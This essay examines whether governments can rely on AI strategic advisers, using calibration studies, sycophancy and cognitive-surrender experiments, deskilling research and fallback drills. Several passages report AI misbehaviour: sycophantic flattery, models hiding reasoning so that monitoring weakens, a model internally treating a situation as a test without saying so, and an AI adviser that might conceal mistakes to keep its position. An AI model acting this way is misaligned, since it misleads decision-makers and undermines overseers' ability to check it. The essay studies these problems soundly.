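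One experiment found a large gap between these two properties. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then attempted them. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they had already been solved or were badly stated.

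| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the research mathematics problems, but it solved nine, each a new result. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. The probabilities were more useful for ranking the problems. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A mathematician could reasonably have used the probabilities to decide where to start, but not to predict how many problems the model would solve.

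The design probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence. A list of problems that the model rated highly will include many that it overrated, and predicting success on an unsolved problem is harder than judging a finished answer. But a leader faces a similar selection effect, because an adviser recommends the option it rated highest, and that option is more likely than the others to be overrated.

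Models do better on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having seen a particular place or object. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of Google's newest at the time, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

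On other tasks, stated confidence can be useless. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of judging a writer's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident on average than others, so a high confidence score mostly reflected which model the user had asked.

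A ministry would therefore need to check how well calibrated its model is on the kind of question it asks. It could do this for factual claims and dated forecasts, but not for recommendations. Checking about a hundred claims would reveal an error as large as the one in the example.

### Declining to answer

An AI model that declines to answer is like an autopilot that disconnects when its speed readings disagree. Declining would be a clear signal if models did it whenever they lacked the knowledge to answer, and only then.

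Models seem to fall short on both counts. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of how models handle unanswerable questions, which found that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining. In their own experiment, most refusals came on questions about the exact wording of well-known texts, and most of these were about copyright. Copyright refusals reflect company policy, so they don't show users what the model doesn't know. Anthropic's models and Google's newer ones rarely refused and instead gave a low probability, which helps only if the user asks for one.

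A minister deciding whether to believe an AI adviser's answer needs to know how often the model guesses, which accuracy rankings do not show. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy. Accuracy measures count correct answers, so guessing instead of abstaining does not lower a model's score.

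### Evidence and reasoning

Cited evidence lets a user check an answer against something outside the model. The strongest check of this kind is in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a proof. Even so, two of ChatGPT's answers in the conjecture experiment relied on conditions being left out of the problem statements. The answers were correct for the problems as written but did not solve the ones mathematicians cared about. The model had also listed as open five conjectures that other people had already solved.

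No tool can verify strategic advice the way a proof checker verifies a mathematical proof, but officials can still open a cited report and see whether it supports the adviser's claim. Checking citations does little to help them notice something important that the adviser left out.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader may spot a bad assumption in it. This written reasoning is becoming a less useful check. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could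 become less effective as AI develops.

Researchers have tried to read a model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe that activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that allows a close reconstruction presumably contains much of the original information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although its output did not mention one. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that the descriptions are accurate.

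Similar methods might improve stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it studied contained well-calibrated information about whether their answers were right. Their stated confidence was almost unrelated to this information, but became considerably more accurate when adjusted to match it.

A ministry that rents a commercial model cannot normally inspect its internals, so it would depend on the developer for such a gauge. According to Lindsey, tools of this kind are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. They also cannot reveal a mistake that leaves no sign inside the model, such as a plausible but wrong picture of a rival cabinet.

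### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is especially a problem for leaders, who would normally take an independent adviser's agreement as evidence that they are right. Agreement is not evidence if the adviser would have agreed with the opposite view too. People noticed the sycophancy of the April 2025 ChatGPT update partly because it was extreme, but milder sycophancy is easier to mistake for good judgement.

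In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told chatbots to persuade people of assigned answers, some of them false, and found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. This correlation does not show that flattery caused the success. Because the chatbots were told to persuade, the study also does not show how often they flatter people in ordinary use.

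Officials can test an AI adviser for sycophancy without knowing the right answer. One official asks whether to impose sanctions and mentions that the minister is in favour. Another asks the same question in a new conversation but says that the minister is against. If the adviser agrees with the minister both times, they should ignore its recommendation. If the recommendation stays the same, the minister's preference did not produce it, though it may still be wrong.

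### The cognitive surrender experiments

Even a good signal works only if people use it, and Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest that many will not look hard for mistakes. The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

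In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, while 238 others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. For each puzzle, a hidden instruction made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 54% | 53% | – |
| Followed its answer, if consulted | 93% | 80% | – |
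| Overrode its answer, if consulted | 7% | 20% | – |
| Solved the puzzle, whether or not they consulted it | 71% | 32% | 46% |

People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of its advice was wrong. Those who happened to get wrong advice more often were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call it *cognitive surrender* when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The term goes somewhat beyond the data, because someone who checks a wrong answer and misses the flaw looks the same in the data as someone who never checks. The 80% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence, since people working alone got more than half of the answers wrong. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure, though it includes the many puzzles for which people did not open the chatbot. If wrong advice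 affected only those who asked for it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

By the same calculation, correct advice raised accuracy by about 46 points. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than those without it. Relying on a chatbot that was wrong half the time did not lower people's average accuracy, because they were wrong at least as often without it. But their success now depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right, and they were poor at telling when it was.

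In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which made it harder to recover from wrong advice. Across all the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got wrong advice rejected it and found the correct answer about 20% of the time. Under the time limit, this fell to about 6%.

An AI's answer can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from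 30 to 76 out of 100.

The participants had little reason to expect such a bad adviser, and chatbots may have given them good answers about films before. The experiments also used puzzles and trivia rather than subjects the participants were experts in. But a minister may be in a similar position after getting good advice on one subject and then asking about another that the adviser doesn't handle well.

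### What helps people notice

Payment and feedback help people spot wrong advice. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, though they still followed it more often than not. They were also slightly more likely to follow correct advice, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

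Because those participants got payment and feedback together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Other evidence suggests that feedback did. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people for correct answers and fined them for wrong ones, but gave them no feedback on how they were doing. In one experiment, this raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI from 2% to 8%. Among people who faced the same stakes without AI, the share was 41%.

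Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback on its own. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. After four conversations with feedback, an assistant that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which the researchers treated as no real difference. People could not tell from the conversations alone that an assistant had been wrong every time.

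These participants had all given an answer, and said how sure they were of it, before they talked to the assistant. Asking a minister to write down their own view first, as the route-planning experiments suggested, may still help, but it is clearly not enough.

People may also be least careful when the AI only gives advice. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an AI agent for everyday tasks. They wanted to approve an email to a professor before the agent sent it, but gave the agent wide latitude on advisory tasks such as comparing internship offers. The sample is tiny, but the reaction is natural because sending an email, unlike reading a recommendation, is visibly irreversible.

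A government could give its officials feedback by recording which of the adviser's factual claims and forecasts turned out to be right. This would teach them when to trust it on those questions, but it could also make them trust it too much on others. Jones and colleagues found that a good record increased people's reliance on AI advisers more than on human ones. A minister who has seen an adviser get 50 facts right may well trust its advice on sanctions too, where ministers will get no comparable feedback.

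## Whether people can take decisions back from an AI adviser

Suppose a minister begins to doubt an AI adviser halfway through a crisis. If the ministry has let the AI do most of the analysis for two years, resuming that work is a handback, even though the minister always kept the formal authority to decide. Like a flight crew, the ministry has to notice the problem, diagnose it and act in the time available.

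| Step | Autopilot that disconnects | AI adviser that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An alarm sounds at once | Nothing happens until somebody becomes suspicious |
| Diagnose | Find out which instrument or system has failed | Find out whether the facts, the forecast or the aim is wrong |
| Act | Fly by hand | Work out different advice and get ministers to agree on it |

### An adviser that keeps answering

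Unlike an autopilot, an AI adviser seldom disconnects when it meets conditions it cannot handle. People notice if it goes offline, but if it misjudges a rival cabinet, it will usually still produce an answer of normal length and tone.

A person therefore has to start the handback, and needs a reason to do so. An embassy might send a report that contradicts the adviser, or something might happen that the adviser had given a 5% chance. Such clues can arrive months after the decision or not at all.

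Diagnosis is also slower than in a cockpit. If an official finds that the adviser overestimated the number of troops on the border, somebody has to work out which of its other conclusions relied on that number. The ministry then has to list alternatives, estimate their effects and consult allies. Practised staff might do this in a few days, if the ministry still has them.

### The colonoscopy studies

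The best-known evidence that AI advice weakens experts' skills comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without AI once they were using it regularly.

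In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Because the study was observational, something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates were partly due to luck. But the later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

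The examinations with the AI switched on are hard to explain by lost skill alone. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the rate from before the tool arrived, although such tools have usually raised detection in trials. Either the doctors had declined by more than the tool could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. (The difference from the earlier rate could also be chance.)

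The closest later test found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they no longer had it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a different measure from the one in the Polish study.

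| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Both studies may be right. The Norwegian result is imprecise enough to allow a drop of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. Those doctors also gained nothing from the tool, so they may never have relied on it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the tool is gone. A ministry in a crisis would still need the skill on its first day without the adviser.

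The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The six-point drop is a reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it is not a measure of what AI does to experts in general.

Randomised trials on simpler tasks give firmer evidence of cause. In the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), some people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and others practised without one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. People who had used it solved 71% of the remaining problems, and the others solved 77%. Among those who had used it, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and people who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, though this comparison was not randomised because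 people chose how to use the assistant. The session took about 15 minutes, so the result may reflect lost momentum more than lost skill.

### Reviewing work without doing it

Officials who read an AI's advice every day but no longer write their own may lose the ability to review it well. People learn to judge an options paper largely by writing such papers and discovering, for example, that an attractive option is unworkable once they work out what it requires of an ally. Reading a finished paper gives practice in assessing the options on the page but much less in thinking of the option it left out, and people who rely on automated aids are already poor at noticing omissions.

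An experiment supports part of this argument. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a simple web game. Some had an AI agent that edited the code for them and let them review each change. Others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and with fewer mistakes, but did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked.

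Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a later quiz about debugging, reading code and the underlying concepts, the skills people need to check AI-written code. Both studies tested people on something new to them, so the results are better evidence about a ministry's recruits than about its veterans, who learned to write advice before the AI arrived.

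People can also lose a skill without noticing. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that someone who stops doing a task knows that they are out of practice, whereas a surgeon who operates successfully with an AI assistant has no obvious reason to suspect that their skills have declined. Their paper is theoretical, but later experiments are consistent with it. With the coding agent, Balepur's weaker students submitted code as accurate as that of the stronger ones, so it was no longer possible to tell from the code who understood it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people's performance with AI overstated how well they later did alone.

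Ministers have always judged work they could not do themselves. Few have drafted a sanctions regime, for example, but they could ask officials who had, and those officials had learned by spending years on first drafts. If the AI writes the first drafts, the ministry may not notice any difference until its experienced staff retire, much as Bainbridge feared for automated plants.

### Why an override can make a decision worse

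Even a timely handback helps only if the person then decides better than the adviser would have. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary), but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision.

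The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

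Most of those experiments used older, narrower AI, but *AutoAnalysis* (2026) found much the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. For it, the same three researchers had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the researchers' own checks on the agents were small.

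Simple arithmetic explains how a person can make things worse. Consider choices between two options, so that overriding right advice always produces a wrong decision and overriding wrong advice a right one. An adviser is right 80 times out of 100, and an official overrides 20 of its recommendations at random. About 16 of those were right and four were wrong, so accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. Overriding helps only if:

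share of wrong advice overridden ÷ share of right advice overridden > adviser's accuracy ÷ (1 − adviser's accuracy)

| Adviser's accuracy | How many times likelier the official must be to override wrong advice than right advice |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 |
| 80% | More than 4 |
| 95% | More than 19 |
| 99% | More than 99 |

In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, people overrode wrong advice about three times as often as right advice. By this formula, overriding at that ratio helps when the adviser is right half the time, as it was in that experiment, but does harm once the adviser is right more than about three-quarters of the time. As advisers improve, people have to become much better at spotting the remaining errors, or their overrides will do more harm than good.

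People may also share those errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online on tasks such as answering factual questions and detecting deception. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of items. Sending questions to people when the AI was unsure raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the hardest items, showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them more accurate, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not get significantly better where the AI was wrong.

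People can sometimes improve on an AI's accuracy even when they seldom overrule it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with about three-quarters for the best AI on the team. The teams gave an answer that differed from both AI responses only 7.7% of the time.

All these studies used tasks with known answers. Nobody knows how often an AI adviser is right about sanctions, so nobody can say which row of the accuracy table applies to a minister. The table also counts all mistakes equally, although some strategic mistakes do much more harm than others. If following a wrong recommendation to launch a strike would do nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, rejecting the recommendation is better whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 10%, even if the adviser is usually more accurate than the minister.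 This supports giving people a veto over irreversible steps, but not the power to order a strike that the adviser opposed.

### When the rival will not wait

An airline crew that needs more time can often circle in a holding pattern or divert to another airport. Delay can be riskier for a government taking a decision back from an AI adviser, because a rival government might exploit it.

AI also makes human review a larger share of the total response time. Suppose a government used to need four days to analyse a crisis, one day for ministers to review the options and one day to carry out their decision. Review took up a sixth of that time. If AI cuts the analysis to an hour, the whole response takes about two days, and review accounts for about half of it. Dropping the review would then nearly double the government's speed.

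The rival can make the same calculation. If it drops its own review and responds in a day, the situation may change before a government that still takes two days can send out its ministers' orders. Both sides might prefer that both keep the review, but each has a reason to drop its own, and merely suspecting that the other has done so may be enough. Time pressure could also affect the advice itself, since GPT-5.2 was far more likely to use nuclear weapons in Payne's wargames when it had a deadline.

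But many strategic decisions allow days or longer. John F. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. In between, several advisers who had first favoured an air strike had time to reconsider. Faster analysis does not make ships cross the Atlantic sooner, and sanctions still take time because they need legal texts and usually the support of allies. The danger is greatest where AI speeds up the action as well as the analysis, as in cyberattacks or financial trading, or where the action was always fast, as with missiles.

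Rules can also protect time for review. US securities rules have long required most public offers to buy a company's shares to stay open for at least 20 business days, so a bidder with a faster AI cannot force shareholders to answer overnight. Countries have no regulator to impose such a rule on them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement set no minimum time for that decision, and neither country can see how long the other's officials spend on it. Agreements about things a rival can observe, such as how far troops stay from a border, may give officials more time to decide, because they lengthen the warning before an attack.

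Rivalry is therefore a serious obstacle to handback in only a fairly small class of decisions. Loss of skill could affect any decision, since even a week to decide is of little use to a ministry where nobody can still do the analysis.

### Drilling the fallback

Many AI policies say that people can take over if the system fails, but not who would do so or whether they have ever tried. Proposals for a more dependable fallback, so far mostly for industrial plants, would require an organisation to demonstrate that it works, for example by running safely for 72 hours without AI. They start with explicit triggers for switching the AI off, so that nobody has to argue about it while the problem gets worse. The table adapts three kinds of trigger to a ministry.

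| Trigger | In a chemical plant | In a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The system looks unhealthy | Sensor data are missing or corrupted | The developer has changed the model, or a cited report proves false |
| The stakes are high | Pressure is approaching the emergency limit | The advice would lead to something irreversible, such as a strike |
| A person has doubts | Readings conflict with the AI's recommendation | A senior analyst disagrees and cannot find out why |

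A named official also needs the authority to order the switch to the fallback without asking the team that runs the AI. Staff need to know which materials they would still have without the AI, such as embassy reports and their own files, and which they would lose, such as the AI's summaries. When the AI returns, it should at first run alongside officials' own work, so that they can compare its advice with what they have written without it.

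A drill can measure each part of the handback inequality. The organisers could plant a false report in the adviser's sources on some days but not others, then record how often officials noticed, how long they took and how often they raised a false alarm. They could test diagnosis by checking whether officials identified which conclusions relied on the false report. They could test action by timing how long a team without AI took to produce its own recommendation. No one can score the recommendation itself, but outside experts could list the facts and options that a competent paper should contain and count how many the team missed.

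The drill has to use problems that the staff have not already worked through with the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to test what people retain after using AI to check claims, describes a study in which AI help improved people's accuracy at the time. However, their judgement of new claims immediately after using it got worse over several weeks. The organisers would also need a comparison, such as earlier drills or a team that does not use AI, to tell whether skills were declining or the exercise was hard.

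If officials expect the fault in a drill, the drill will overstate their skill, as it did for the pilots who knew that a stall was coming. A ministry that rehearses the same failure every year may get good at handling only that one. And ten drills without a missed fault would still be consistent with officials missing about one in four faults, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

They also take staff time, and the better the adviser performs, the more wasteful they will look. Regular work without AI may be easier to sustain. A ministry could give one routine question in ten to a team that answers it without AI, while the adviser answers it separately. The team would stay in practice, and the ministry would learn where their answers differ before it has to choose between them in a crisis.

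## The argument that delegating to AI advisers is unlike delegating to an autopilot

A minister whose critics call it reckless to rely on an AI adviser might answer that passengers rely on autopilots every day. That answer works only if whatever makes it reasonable to rely on an autopilot also applies to the adviser. The case against it has three premises:

1. Delegating to an autopilot is defensible because it has a bounded operating regime: tested limits, a reliable signal of its state, and a handback that works in the time available.
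2. Strategic AI advice has no such regime.
3. Nothing else does the same work for strategic AI advice.

If these premises are true, the comparison with autopilots does not justify relying on the adviser. The missing regime is enough to defeat the comparison as the minister stated it. The last premise rules out a revised version, in which the minister admits that the adviser has no operating envelope but says that something else keeps it in check, as something presumably does with human advisers.

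### What the argument does not claim

If an AI adviser is too unlike an autopilot, the comparison does not justify the minister's reliance on the AI. But the minister may still be right to rely on it, for example if the alternative is a tired official with an hour to read 300 pages of cables. To show that the reliance is wrong, critics would have to compare the adviser with whatever the minister would use instead.

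A further claim is that the minister has given up human agency, the capacity to set aims and act on them. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies are responding to AI risks, includes delegating key decisions to AI in its definition of lost agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, offers a reason: people who let an assistant make an important choice, such as whether to quit a job, may no longer be the ultimate source of their own actions. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) makes the strongest claim, which is that AI will restrict its users' control even when it does what they intend, because its preferred solutions increasingly influence their choices.

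That seems too sweeping. A navy that learns sooner where a rival's ships are can do more. Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the loss of human agency at the research organisation RAND, says in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, since he can now build apps and simulations.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more useful standard, under which people keep meaningful agency if they can in practice shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements for using AI. It does not count temporary delegation as permanent loss. By this standard, a minister who follows an untested adviser for a month and then drops it has been reckless, but the country has kept its agency. If the country could no longer remove the adviser, it would have lost agency even if every recommendation were excellent.

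### Whether a safety record is enough

Most passengers know nothing about certification and trust autopilots because flights rarely crash, so perhaps the safety record alone justifies their trust. Philosophers have a general version of this idea, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the track-record argument. If an authority reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by adopting its answer in place of your own reasoning, because mixing in your own judgement risks making the answer less accurate.

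This is partly right, since people reasonably took aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But a record covers only the conditions in which it accumulated, so users still need to know whether the next case is of the same kind. An autopilot's record also depends partly on the pilots. The 13 other flights that investigators compared with Air France 447 count as successes only because the crews took over.

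The premise about autopilots is therefore too strict. Users can justifiably rely on a system that performs well in conditions they can recognise, and aviation achieves this by restricting autopilots to a bounded operating regime. An AI adviser could earn the same trust through a long enough record of good performance. AI advisers have the beginnings of such a record for forecasts of public events by a set date, but not for recommendations in a crisis.

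Lange does not think that an AI's answer should replace the user's own reasons, even if its record is good. Users should defer by default to a system that has demonstrated its superiority, but should withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
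- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

The default doesn't apply to advice on sanctions, because nobody has validated a system in that domain. Lange expects few current systems to qualify, with narrow medical imaging tools among those that come close. The exception for overlooked reasons is rather loose, since almost anyone who dislikes a recommendation can think of something it may have missed. One of Lange's remedies is to give the system the missing fact and ask again, which at least shows whether the fact changes its answer.

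### One crisis, three levels of advice

A defender of AI advice can also accept that an open-ended adviser has no operating envelope and propose narrowing its task until it has one. How far this works depends on what the ministry asks. In a hypothetical crisis, for example, a rival's naval squadron leaves port and heads towards an island that the government has promised to defend.

At the lowest level, the AI estimates when the ships will reach the island, which is 1,800 nautical miles away. The voyage takes 100 hours at 18 knots, 120 at 15 and 150 at 12. The navy can test such estimates on thousands of past voyages and check this one within a week. A wider range of arrival times can indicate poor tracking data, and an officer with a chart can redo the calculation in minutes. This task comes close to having a bounded operating regime, but its limits would have to include the assumptions that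 the squadron is really going to the island and is not disguising its position.

At the next level, the AI ranks the government's possible responses. Suppose that it forecasts how likely each is to make the squadron turn back and how likely each is to lead to fighting. A simple way to combine the two is:

score = chance of turning back − c × chance of fighting

Here c is how bad fighting would be relative to how good it would be for the squadron to turn back. The forecasts in the table are invented.

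| Response | Squadron turns back | Fighting | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 3 | Score if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send warships | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.20 |
| Threaten sanctions | 50% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Offer talks | 30% | 2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The AI ranks warships first if c is 1, sanctions first if c is 3 and talks first if c is 10, even though its forecasts are the same each time. If ministers choose c, the AI is only doing arithmetic on its forecasts, which they can treat as unproven. But if the AI supplies c, perhaps without mentioning it, it has made the judgement the ranking depends on.

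At the highest level, the AI recommends the aim. It might advise the government to give up the island in exchange for settling a border dispute elsewhere. No value of c can help to assess this advice, because the formula assumes that the government wants the squadron to turn back. Ministers have to decide what the island is worth to the country and what they owe to the people who live there, and past outcomes can't settle that, just as they can't settle the aim of sanctions.

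Narrowing the task is therefore a good reason to use AI for arrival times, but it does not support using AI for strategic advice, because a system confined to arrival times no longer gives such advice.

It is also hard to keep a task narrow. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur describes building AI tools in government under a rule that the AI must not make decisions. One popular use is sorting the public's responses to a consultation by theme. Identifying someone's main point takes judgement, and the resulting themes affect which policies look reasonable later. In the island crisis, an AI that only summarises cables has to choose whether to keep an ambassador's remark that the rival's defence minister wants a way out. If it leaves the remark out, talks will look hopeless to readers of the summary.

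Human summarisers make such choices too, and benjosaur accepts that a different outcome does not by itself prove that people have lost agency. Automating a step that involves no judgement, such as forwarding every report to a fixed list of people, does not reduce anyone's agency.

### Human advisers have no operating envelope either

Leaders have always relied on advisers nobody has certified. If that is reasonable, it must be for some reason other than an operating envelope, and the same reason might justify relying on an AI. Four limits on human advisers seem to matter most.

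| Limit | How it works on a human adviser | What carries over to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rival advice | Colleagues and opponents look for mistakes | Other models can look too, but may share the same blind spots |
| Dismissal | Bad advisers lose their posts, and the others take more care | The ministry can switch models, but the threat may not make an AI careful |
| Liability | An adviser can face disgrace, or prosecution for corruption | The developer and the users can, but the AI cannot |
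| Shared interests | The adviser has to live in the country that takes the advice | Very little, unless developers can build in equivalent concerns |

Seeking rival advice is the practice that carries over best to AI advisers, as long as the ministry keeps some human advisers among the rivals. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that decisions that millions of people once made separately could in effect pass to a few models. It adds that voters can remove a president who takes more risk than they are comfortable with, while AI systems may escape such oversight. Voters could still remove a minister who relied on an AI, but the next minister might consult the same model.

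Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, sees an advantage in rival leaders all having AI advisers they trust. The leaders would share an understanding of the situation and the consequences of their moves, which should make accidental conflict less likely. This is plausible for facts such as where the squadron is. But if both governments use the same model and it misjudges how one of them will react, neither has an independent way to catch the mistake.

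Dismissal works on human advisers partly because it lets a ministry replace bad ones, and a ministry can also replace a bad AI adviser if it has an alternative. Dismissal also works because human advisers fear it, but the threat would have no effect on an AI that does not care about its position. An AI that did care might hide its mistakes or flatter the minister, as human courtiers have often done.

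*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) describes AI assistants that agree fluently but without calibrated judgement, in decisions whose outcomes arrive too late to correct them. It proposes that people and the AI settle the premises that matter to the decision together, instead of the AI just producing an answer. In the island crisis, they would have to agree on the value of c and on whether the squadron is bound for the island.

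Liability is one reason for keeping a person in charge. In a statement quoted in *Unmitigated?*, Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, says AI is "most defensible" when it assists human decisions, partly for reasons of culpability. Keeping a person in charge ensures that somebody is answerable, but the nearest human may then be blamed for an error they had little chance of detecting.

An AI adviser also has some advantages over a human one. It does not get tired, and a ministry can ask it the same question a thousand times, changing one detail each time. Lange notes that it has no social or economic pressures of its own, although its developer does.

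The limits on human advisers often fail, too. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's analysts dissented from the nuclear claim in the same document, but the US still invaded Iraq.

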